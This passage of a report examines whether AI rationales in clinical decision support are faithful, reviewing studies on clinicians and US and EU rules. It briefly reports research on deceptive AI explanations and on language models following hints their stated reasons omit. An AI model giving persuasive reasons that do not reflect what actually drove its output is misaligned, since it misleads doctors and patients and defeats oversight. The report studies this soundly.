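Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the confidence score alone was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035). GPT-4V rarely invented a sign. More often it cited a standard warning sign that was only partly present, such as one half of a harmless mole not matching the other. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

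The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph. When they worked alone, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall, and its mistakes hardly affected their accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a sign that clinical experience protects doctors from convincing but wrong explanations.

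That may be true, but accuracy of 11.5% could not fall much further. Xu, Hu and colleagues try to address this objection by comparing the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. But this measure also picks up people who find the task hard. A physician who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so could easily count as deferential.

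The order of events may matter for physicians too. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. This comparison is fairer because the task was equally hard in both groups, but the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of only about 19 each.

Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations, compared with 0.084 when the physicians worked alone. This is useful because doctors who know when they are unsure can at least ask a colleague.

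The dermatologists had only to rate how correct and how informative each explanation was, but their agreement was modest, at 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If specialists disagree about which explanations are good, a primary care physician is unlikely to sort them reliably in the time between patients.

### When the reason is empty

People may also accept explanations that contain no information, which psychologists call "placebic". The term comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier by saying they had to make copies. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) concludes from the experiment that people notice when a reason is missing but may accept an empty one, especially when little is at stake.

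In a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of a prototype app that gave dietary advice, empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that false explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

This may apply less to clinicians. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, a placebo explanation did not make clinicians noticeably more likely to follow the AI. Choosing a drug for a depressed patient is also a bigger decision than letting someone use a photocopier, so clinicians may read the reason more carefully.

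### Why faulty reasons get through

Xu, who led the dermatology study, told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. That check can expose a medically unsound reason, but it can't show whether the model used a sound one, as in the embolism example.

People with less knowledge may miss unsound reasons too. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments in which plausible advice led people to trust wrong information, particularly when they knew little about the subject. An explanation can also change what the reader sees. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read "irregular border" may see an ambiguous border as irregular. The photograph then seems to confirm the explanation.

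Checking also takes time. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations helped less experienced staff but added work and risked confirming what clinicians already believed. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* found that clinicians in HIV care judged the software by comparing it with their own judgement and didn't want an explanation every time. A doctor who leans towards the same wrong answer as the software therefore has little reason to open its explanation.

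But time pressure is probably not the only cause. Cecil and colleagues repeated one of their CV experiments with a different time limit, and participants' accuracy when the advice was wrong hardly changed (61.1% and 62.1%).

Better-designed explanations may encourage people to check the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that people reading X-rays for fluid around the lungs checked the image more when the explanation included something they could verify. Each X-ray was paired with the same advice throughout, either right or wrong, so the study can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the image.

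### The missing experiment

To find out whether faithfulness itself matters to clinicians, researchers would have to keep the advice and the medical soundness of the reason the same and change only whether the reason is faithful. None of the experiments described here does this:

| Experiment | Was the reason medically sound? | Was it faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | No | Roughly |
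| He and colleagues, shuffled lists | No | No |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues, written explanations | Sometimes | No known link to the classifier |

The closest study is *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), which did not involve clinicians. It compared faithful explanations, random explanations and no explanations for classifiers of different accuracy. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, people trusted the system most if its explanations were faithful and least if they were random. But the random explanations also looked like nonsense, so people could have been reacting to that.

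An experiment could show one group of doctors a faithful reason and another group an unfaithful but equally sound one. It would need to include a hidden error that the faithful reason would help doctors discover. If the doctors only read the reason and decide, the two groups may not differ, because neither can see whether its reason is faithful.

Suppose a patient has a hot, swollen knee. An AI system diagnoses gout, but the joint is actually infected. The system relied on a high uric acid result, which the laboratory had mixed up with another patient's. If the explanation faithfully cites that result, the doctor might ring the laboratory and find the mistake. An unfaithful explanation might instead cite the patient's two similar attacks in the past, which did happen and also point to gout. The doctor might then confirm the attacks with the patient and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

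A full experiment could work like this:

1. Researchers build two points-based models that give the same advice on each test case but rely on different facts. One uses the uric acid result and ignores earlier attacks, and the other does the opposite. Ablation tests confirm this.
2. They write one reason for each fact. Each sentence is then faithful for one model and unfaithful for the other, so the wording can't explain the results.
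3. Doctors who don't know which model is which rate the reasons. The researchers keep only pairs that are equally convincing and equally sound on the information in the record.
4. In some cases, the researchers corrupt the fact that the model used, which makes the advice wrong. Participants can verify any fact they choose, but each check costs them time.
5. The researchers randomly assign clinicians to see faithful reasons, unfaithful reasons or none. They count how often each group catches the errors, how often it abandons right advice and how long it takes.

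Without the group given no reasons, researchers couldn't tell whether faithful reasons helped or unfaithful ones did harm by sending doctors to check the wrong thing.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most done so far. Suppose clinicians catch 30% of wrong advice when the stated reasons are unfaithful and 40% when they are faithful. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 356 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each clinician saw four such cases, each group would need at least 89 clinicians, and probably well over 100, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

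## What must software show a clinician under US rules?

No US rule expressly requires the rationale that software gives to reflect how it produced its recommendation. CDS can stay outside device regulation if it lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but the statute doesn't define "basis". It could mean the evidence that supports a recommendation or the process that produced it. When a language model gives medically sound reasons that had little influence on its output, which meaning applies can determine whether the FDA regulates the product.

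### The four criteria

Congress created the exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US statute on drugs and devices. CDS is not a device if it is:

1. not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor
2. intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records, clinical studies or practice guidelines
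3. intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
4. intended to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software that meets all four criteria is called non-device CDS. The rule on images excludes any tool that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin, however good its explanations are. The FDA also treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The requirement of independent review therefore matters most for software that works from lab results, diagnoses and written notes.

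A company doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell non-device CDS, so in practice it decides for itself whether its product qualifies. The statute still lets the health secretary bring a product back under device regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only by a formal order, after giving notice and inviting comments.

### What the FDA recommends showing

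The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
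- the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

Most of this information describes the product as a whole, so a manual could cover it. Only the information about the individual patient, including what is missing, has to change from case to case.

The FDA adds that clinicians will better understand the basis for a recommendation if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Its three examples are matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, comparing the data with a reference database, and ranking options by a set scheme. Given enough time, a person could do any of these by hand. The agency also warns against information overload and wants the most "decision-relevant" information to come first, with more detail available.

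One of the FDA's hypothetical products shows what falls short. It suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have time to think. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because clinicians can't tell which information it considers, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or what "the key variables that influenced the recommendations" were.

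The other product ranks depression treatments by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. It fails because users can't read the full study reports, and because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

According to the guidance, developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their product allows independent review. The FDA doesn't say which cases, or what result would be good enough. A usability test can show whether clinicians find and understand the stated basis, but not whether that basis is faithful. For instance, the second doctor in the embolism example would have understood "recent surgery and a fast heart rate."

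Because the guidance isn't binding, a developer can take another approach as long as clinicians can independently review the basis.

### Decisions that leave no time for review

The FDA thinks software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the independent-review requirement, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The agency bases this on automation bias and also considers how automated the software is. An embolism alert in an emergency department would therefore fail the requirement regardless of the reasons it displayed.

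The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings. The FDA's examples help only a little. Software that suggests intravenous fluids for a hospital patient from a daily blood panel can escape regulation, but software that uses daily heart rate and similar data to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospitalization can't, partly because the FDA considers that decision time-critical.

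Excluding urgent decisions is sensible, but having time doesn't mean that review will work, as the trial in Pakistan showed.

### When only one option is appropriate

The FDA interprets "recommendations" to exclude a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, so software is more likely to avoid regulation if it offers a list of options. When a patient has only one sensible option, a developer might pad the list with bad ones to stay exempt.

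The 2026 guidance deals with this through enforcement discretion, which means that the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules. The discretion applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. These are some of the FDA's examples:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
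| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than the statutory exclusion, because the FDA can withdraw it without asking Congress. Clinicians must still be able to review the product's recommendations independently, so a language model that gives a single diagnosis has to show the basis for it.

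Another limit could be a problem for language models. One of the FDA's examples is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis. The software loses enforcement discretion if it relies on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A model that retrieves and cites a guideline could satisfy this requirement for the cited passage, but satisfying it for everything the model learned in training would be much harder.

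### What changed from 2022

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The most valuable change for developers is probably the enforcement discretion. Under the 2022 version, software that produced a risk score for a specific disease was a device because the score did not count as a recommendation.

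The FDA also changed where urgency and automation count. In 2022 these factors helped decide whether software was providing a recommendation at all, and they now count under independent review. Software has to meet every criterion to avoid being a device, so an urgent alert is a device either way, and Covington sees the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software as unchanged. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* therefore overstates the change when it concludes that the move expanded what software can do without becoming a device. The 6 January version kept a line from the old approach, which National Law Review suspected was an oversight, and the FDA deleted it on 29 January.

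The 2022 version recommended a summary of the logic or methods behind the software's recommendations. In a less noticed edit, the 2026 version changed this to a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. Developers can now describe the process in less detail.

The guidance has little to do with AI specifically. It lists AI techniques among the approaches a product might use, alongside expert panels and statistical modelling. The FDA addressed generative AI separately in an August 2026 discussion paper.

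### Does "basis" mean evidence or process?

For the software that the FDA mostly has in mind, there is little doubt that the stated rationale produced the recommendation. The kidney disease tool in the guidance matches a patient's data to a practice guideline. That guideline is both the evidence for the recommendation and the rule the program followed, so a doctor who checks one has checked the other. A language model, however, can cite a guideline that played no part in its answer.

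The best argument for the evidence reading is the FDA's own wording. In the kidney example, the FDA refers to "the practice guidelines that are the basis of the recommendations", and it describes clinical studies the same way in an example about cancer drugs. The depression tool fails because users can't read the studies. The word "independently" also supports this reading, because a doctor can look up a guideline and judge it for herself, but she can't independently review the inside of a neural network. The statute's stated aim is that she should not rely primarily on the recommendation. If she reads the guideline, agrees that it applies and prescribes the drug, she has used her own judgement, however the software reached its recommendation.

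The best argument for the process reading comes from the mammogram tool. One of its failings is that clinicians can't learn which variables "influenced" the recommendations, and a factor that supports a recommendation without affecting it hasn't influenced it. The FDA also wants developers to identify the inputs "used to generate the recommendations", and in the cancer example it wants the software to show both the studies and the basis for the order of the list.

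The statute's wording also offers some support. It refers to the basis for the recommendations that the software presents, which suggests the grounds on which the software made them. If a colleague recommended an operation to gain surgical experience but cited a journal article in its favour, few people would call the article the basis for his recommendation.

### One tool under both readings

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to suggest drugs for type 2 diabetes. The model reads the patient's written record and gives the doctor a ranked list, with reasons and links to a current guideline. The labelling describes the intended patients, the inputs, the training data and the test results. The decisions are not urgent, and the tool does not analyse images or signals.

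For a 66-year-old woman who already takes metformin, the tool ranks dapagliflozin first "because she has chronic kidney disease". That is a sound choice because dapagliflozin protects the kidneys as well as lowering blood sugar, and guidelines recommend drugs of its type for patients like her.

An engineer then runs an ablation test. When she deletes every trace of the kidney disease, dapagliflozin still ranks first. Next, she restores it and deletes a referral letter in which another doctor proposed dapagliflozin. The drug drops to third, although the rationale never mentioned the letter.

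Under the evidence reading, this tool meets the independent-review requirement. The doctor can confirm the kidney disease, open the guideline and see that it applies. Under the process reading, it has the same fault as the mammogram tool, because it hides the variable that had the most influence. The result also depends on what the tool displays:

| Reason displayed for dapagliflozin | Evidence reading | Process reading |
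|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, with the guideline | Not a device | Device |
| The other doctor's letter | Probably a device | Not a device |
| Both | Not a device | Not a device |

The software and its recommendation are identical in all three rows. If the software counts as a device, it is subject to misbranding law, and the company will probably need a 510(k) or another form of premarket review unless an exemption or an FDA enforcement policy applies. If it isn't a device, the company can start selling it immediately.

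A company could satisfy both readings by displaying both reasons, which would add one line to the screen. But it would first have to run ablation tests to find out about the letter, and a company that adopts the evidence reading has no reason to run them.

### Which reading is better?

Under a strict process reading, no product built on a language model could qualify as non-device software, because nobody can state everything that produced the model's output. Yet the FDA lists AI techniques among the approaches that non-device software may use, which implies that some AI products can qualify. A workable version of this reading would require only the main factors, supported by tests, much as Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree.

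The evidence reading sets too low a standard. A company could take any opaque model that works from patient records and add a second program that searches the literature for support. The tool in the dermatology study had a similar design. It would be a device anyway because it analysed photographs, but a tool that applied the same design to written records could escape regulation. The second program would also find something to cite when the recommendation was wrong, and the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study often abandoned a correct answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one.

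The guidance is best read as requiring software to show both the evidence for a recommendation and the main factors that produced it. The FDA asks for evidence throughout its examples, and the mammogram tool fails partly because it doesn't show the factors. But the FDA has never said that those factors must be faithful, and it says only that showing how the logic applies to the patient "will aid" understanding. A company could reasonably argue that showing the evidence is enough. If the dispute reached a court, the judges would interpret the statute for themselves, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

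The company could also argue from intent, because the statutory test depends on what the software is intended to do, not on whether it succeeds. A developer who sincerely believes that the displayed reasons are the real ones could say that the product is intended to enable review. That argument becomes much weaker if its own engineers have discovered the role of the referral letter. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason not to check what drives the software's output.

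For now, the evidence reading will probably prevail in practice, because companies classify their own products and that reading costs less to satisfy. The FDA could settle its position with a sentence or two and one more example, such as a tool that cites the right guideline but would have given the same recommendation without the facts that make the guideline apply.

### What regulated devices must show

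The rules on explanations are in some ways looser once software counts as a device. The maker has to support its claims about what the product does, but no general rule requires the product to display a reason for each output, so a pneumonia detector can show only a score.

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published nonbinding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as how clearly the relevant people receive appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" exempt every model whose logic nobody can explain. The principles also describe logic as information about how the device reached a result or about the basis for a recommendation, which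 leaves open the same choice between process and evidence.

The FDA followed with a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, covering a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025). It recommends what companies should submit to the FDA before marketing a device with at least one AI function, and how they should design and maintain it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). On labelling, the draft recommends telling users that the device uses AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performed in testing and what its known limits are. It includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary of these facts.

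The draft doesn't appear to have become final. The comment period closed in April 2025 with 48 submissions, some of which questioned whether the guidance should apply to every kind of AI or only to advanced types, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. The FDA then put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines the B-list as guidance the FDA intends to publish "as resources permit". The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, and the fiscal year ended on 30 September with no sign of a final version.

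The displayed reason matters most legally for non-device CDS, which the FDA doesn't review before sale, because the doctor may have only that reason to judge the output by. For a device, regulators can at least examine evidence that the output is accurate, and a missing or unfaithful rationale does less harm if the output is usually right.

### The end of the federal model card

Another federal rule requires developers to disclose information about predictive tools, whether or not the tools are devices, but most of that requirement is about to end. The rule is part of a certification programme for electronic health records run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to National Law Review.

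The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied, such as sepsis alerts. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The rule required 31 attributes from January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers had to write them in plain language but could put them behind a link. They also had to apply risk management to these tools.

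The California Attorney General (2026) compared the 31 attributes to a nutrition label. A hospital could learn from them what had gone into a tool, but not why it had flagged a particular patient, so a developer could disclose all of them and still display unfaithful rationales.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* sets out the HTI-5 proposal to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would remove the source attributes, which ONC called the AI model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

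ONC backed down on much of this but still removed the model card. The final rule cuts only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it drops both the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The rule was published in the *Federal Register* on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

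According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most people who commented on the model card wanted to keep it, and some pointed out that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

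That objection seems right. A doctor seeing a patient has little use for a description of the training data, but a purchasing committee can use it to reject a tool that the developer tested on very different patients. ONC's point about the FDA is also weak for non-device CDS, which the FDA doesn't regulate.

To stay outside FDA review, a tool must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case in concluding that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for such tools. The information the FDA recommends providing for this purpose overlaps heavily with the old model card, but it isn't mandatory like the fixed list of 31 items that came with certification.

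Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every model update. A hospital that does this could also ask for the results of rerunning the model with the stated reasons deleted, which the federal card never included.

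## What must an explanation do under European rules?

In Europe, software isn't exempt from device regulation just because a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. Most clinical AI tools are medical devices, and most will also be high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. From August 2028, the Act will require the makers of these systems to help hospitals interpret the output, but it doesn't expressly require a displayed reason to be faithful. The closest thing to a faithfulness standard is a 2025 court ruling about a credit score, which probably doesn't apply to a tool whose output a doctor genuinely reviews.

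### How one tool comes under two laws

The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. It sorts devices by risk into classes I to III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or above, depending on how much harm those decisions could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in these classes, or their makers, before sale.

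The AI Act builds on this system by treating a device that uses AI as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, according to joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and MDCG (2025), the group through which member states coordinate device regulation. The same test applies to AI safety components of devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists clinical decision-support software among the products that this test automatically makes high-risk.

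The hypothetical diabetes tool ranks drugs for a patient and links to a guideline. In the United States, its maker could argue that the tool isn't a device because the doctor can open the guideline. In Europe, it would be at least class IIa, and therefore high-risk, regardless of how good its reasons were.

Some tools still fall outside the high-risk rules. Under MDCG's guidance, a device that a hospital makes for its own use isn't high-risk. A general chatbot isn't a medical device if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even if doctors regularly ask it for diagnoses.

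Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, AI that only provides user assistance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. A company that sells a diagnostic model with a separate language model that writes the reasons, as in the dermatology study, should not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by calling the second model user assistance. If the company sells both as one device, the whole product is high-risk anyway. If it doesn't, a persuasive reason for a wrong diagnosis can still endanger a patient, although the dermatology study found that effect in laypeople and not in physicians.

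### What the instructions must say about explanations

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the maker to design the system so that the "deployer", the organisation that uses it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer here is usually the hospital. The maker must also give the deployer instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A tool that displays only a score can therefore comply. The maker must also describe the technical measures that help the deployer interpret the output, but these don't have to include a reason for each patient.

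The word "correct" applies to the instructions, not to the rationale that appears on the screen for a particular patient. But the instructions have to describe the rationale somehow, and an unfaithful one is hard to describe correctly. In the invented ablation test, the diabetes tool's first choice depended on another doctor's letter, not on the kidney disease that it gave as its reason. The maker could choose between these descriptions:

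| What the instructions say about the reasons | Does this satisfy Article 13? |
|---|---|
| "The tool shows the facts that determined its ranking." | No, because the statement is incorrect |
| "The tool shows facts that support its ranking. They may not have determined it." | Probably, as far as the instructions go |
| Nothing | Probably not, because the instructions are incomplete |

In the last case, the maker could reply that it had nothing to describe, because reasons that didn't determine the ranking don't "explain" it. That argument would be awkward because the maker displays those reasons under the heading "Why this drug?"

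The honest description helps a hospital decide what to buy. It is less useful to the doctor, who is probably no more likely to read it while treating patients than US clinicians were to open the federal model card.

Another part of Article 13 offers better support for faithfulness. The instructions must disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance that may put health at risk when people use the system as intended or misuse it in a foreseeable way. If the diabetes tool repeats a colleague's suggestion without mentioning it, a doctor may count that colleague's opinion twice. The maker should disclose this risk if it knows about it, and probably even if it never ran the test, because published studies have shown language models following hints that their rationales leave out. Not having run the test is a better defence under the US standard, which depends on what the maker intends.

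### What device law adds

According to MDCG, the Medical Device Regulation requires instructions for use to cover the device's intended purpose, operation and limitations and, where applicable, to describe how an AI component contributes to the device's performance. The maker's technical documentation must describe how the software processes inputs and generates outputs, but that file is for the notified body and the authorities, not the doctor. Unlike Article 13 of the AI Act, the regulation lets makers of class I and IIa devices omit instructions if people can use the product safely without them.

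None of this specifically requires the software to explain an individual output. A separate ban on misleading claims applies to whatever the maker says about the software. Device law does require software to be repeatable and reliable in line with its intended use. That could be a problem for language models, whose stated reasons varied widely from run to run in Bolla and colleagues' tests. If a company says its tool is intended to explain its recommendations, a notified body could reasonably ask why the explanation keeps changing. Even a consistent explanation could still be unfaithful to how the tool reached its recommendation.

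The MDCG guidance goes further than the wording of either law. It says that makers of high-risk devices must enable deployers to understand how the system "functions and reaches its outputs", which seems to require an account of the real process. But the guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't say how faithful that account must be. It also recommends interpretation tools that make outputs "meaningful and trustworthy", but a plausible rationale can make an output seem trustworthy without being faithful.

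Some explainability techniques directly provide information relevant to a system's output, but Guided Backpropagation, which is also an explainability technique, failed Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a compliance guide from the AAI Institute, treats explainability techniques as directly providing this information, so engineers could easily conclude that any standard explanation method will do.

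### Can a doctor oversee software that gives an unfaithful reason?

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the people who supervise a high-risk system. The maker must design it so that they can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
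- interpret the output correctly, using for example the interpretation tools available
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

The text doesn't explicitly require explanations to be faithful, so that requirement has to be inferred from the purpose of this list. In the invented case of the infected knee, the faithful reason pointed the doctor towards the laboratory's mistake, while the unfaithful one pointed her towards earlier attacks that were real. It is hard to argue that a doctor who saw only the unfaithful reason could interpret the output correctly or detect the anomaly.

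A manufacturer could reasonably reply that interpreting an output correctly might only mean knowing that "80%" is a probability and that the model does poorly in children. The interpretation tools are only an example in Article 14, and a doctor can often catch an error by examining the patient, without knowing why the software made it.

The rules are most sensibly read as requiring a manufacturer to show that its proposed method of human oversight works. If it relies on warnings about unusual patients or missing data, it needs evidence that those warnings are effective. If it relies on doctors checking the displayed reasons, it needs to show that the reasons are faithful enough for doctors to find errors this way. MDCG notes that the AI Act requires manufacturers to validate transparency and human oversight as well as accuracy, but gives them flexibility in how they do it.

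The provision on automation bias only requires the maker to enable supervisors to stay aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead. The trial in Pakistan supports them, because flawed recommendations misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output. The 2026 amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff. Makers and hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

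### Who can demand an explanation under Article 86?

Article 86 gives some patients a right to an explanation, which Articles 13 and 14 don't. A person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. When the deployer is a hospital, the patient holds this right against the hospital, and a doctor can't use it to make the manufacturer explain an output.

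Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most medical devices aren't on that list, because they count as high-risk under device law instead. So if a mammogram model missed a woman's cancer, she couldn't invoke Article 86.

Emergency medicine may be different, because the list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The phrase comes at the end of a sentence about dispatching ambulances and fire engines, so a hospital could argue that it covers only dispatch. The more natural reading includes software that decides which emergency department patients a doctor should see first. The invented embolism alert would fall outside the list if it only suggested a diagnosis, but probably inside if the hospital used the same score to rank waiting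 patients.

The list also includes systems that assess eligibility for public health care. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority's system that sends mammogram invitations, which is high-risk if it also assesses whether each person is eligible for screening. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care generally isn't on the list.

A maker can sometimes argue that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The maker must document that assessment and register the system. Makers can't use this argument for systems that profile people, which probably include tools that predict a patient's health. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover this self-assessment and include a section on preventing circumvention.

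Even when Article 86 applies, the explanation it requires may not reveal what drove the software's output. Suppose a triage tool gives a man with chest pain a low priority because somebody typed his age as 27 instead of 72. A nurse agrees with the tool, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. The hospital could explain that the tool rated him as low-risk and that the nurse relied on his normal pulse. That would cover the role of the AI and the main elements of the hospital's decision without mentioning the wrong age.

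*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. This is a good point, because people can't correct an error that nobody tells them about. But Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't explicitly state that standard.

The starting date is also confusing. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. The amendment didn't postpone the article, but it did postpone the rules that make systems on the list high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, a hospital can argue that no system qualifies.

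### The credit score case

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides a similar one. In the leading case, described in CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, an Austrian mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The customer asked for meaningful information about the logic involved, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it. Another court in Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court what the company needed to disclose.

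In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to personal data to reach the result, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the explanation must make clear which of the person's data the company used.

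The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula wouldn't be a clear enough explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An outsider can then check whether the explanation is faithful to the system.

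The phrase "actually applied" comes closer to a faithfulness standard than anything in Articles 13, 14 or 86. A sound reason found afterwards wouldn't satisfy it. If the diabetes patient could invoke the ruling, "because you have kidney disease" would be the wrong answer. A better answer would give the result of an ablation test in plain words, such as "without the other doctor's letter, this drug would have ranked third".

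But the standard is easier to apply to a credit score, where a company can often list the factors and their weights, than to a language model. Nobody can fully explain what such a model does with a patient's record. Changing one fact at a time can also mislead when two facts stand in for each other, as in the gout example. The Court didn't set out a test for such cases or say how accurate an approximate explanation must be.

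The explanation also comes too late to help with the decision. A patient receives it on request, perhaps weeks later, but the doctor needed to know about the letter when she was choosing the drug.

### When a doctor reviews the output

The ruling concerns automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A doctor's own decision normally falls outside it, even if she consulted software first.

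A human at the end of the process doesn't always settle the matter, though. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it. A hospital's position would therefore depend on how its staff use the tool:

| How the hospital uses the tool | Does the duty to explain apply? |
|---|---|
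| The software refuses a patient an urgent appointment without human involvement | Probably |
| A nurse confirms nearly every triage score within seconds | Arguably, because she draws strongly on the score |
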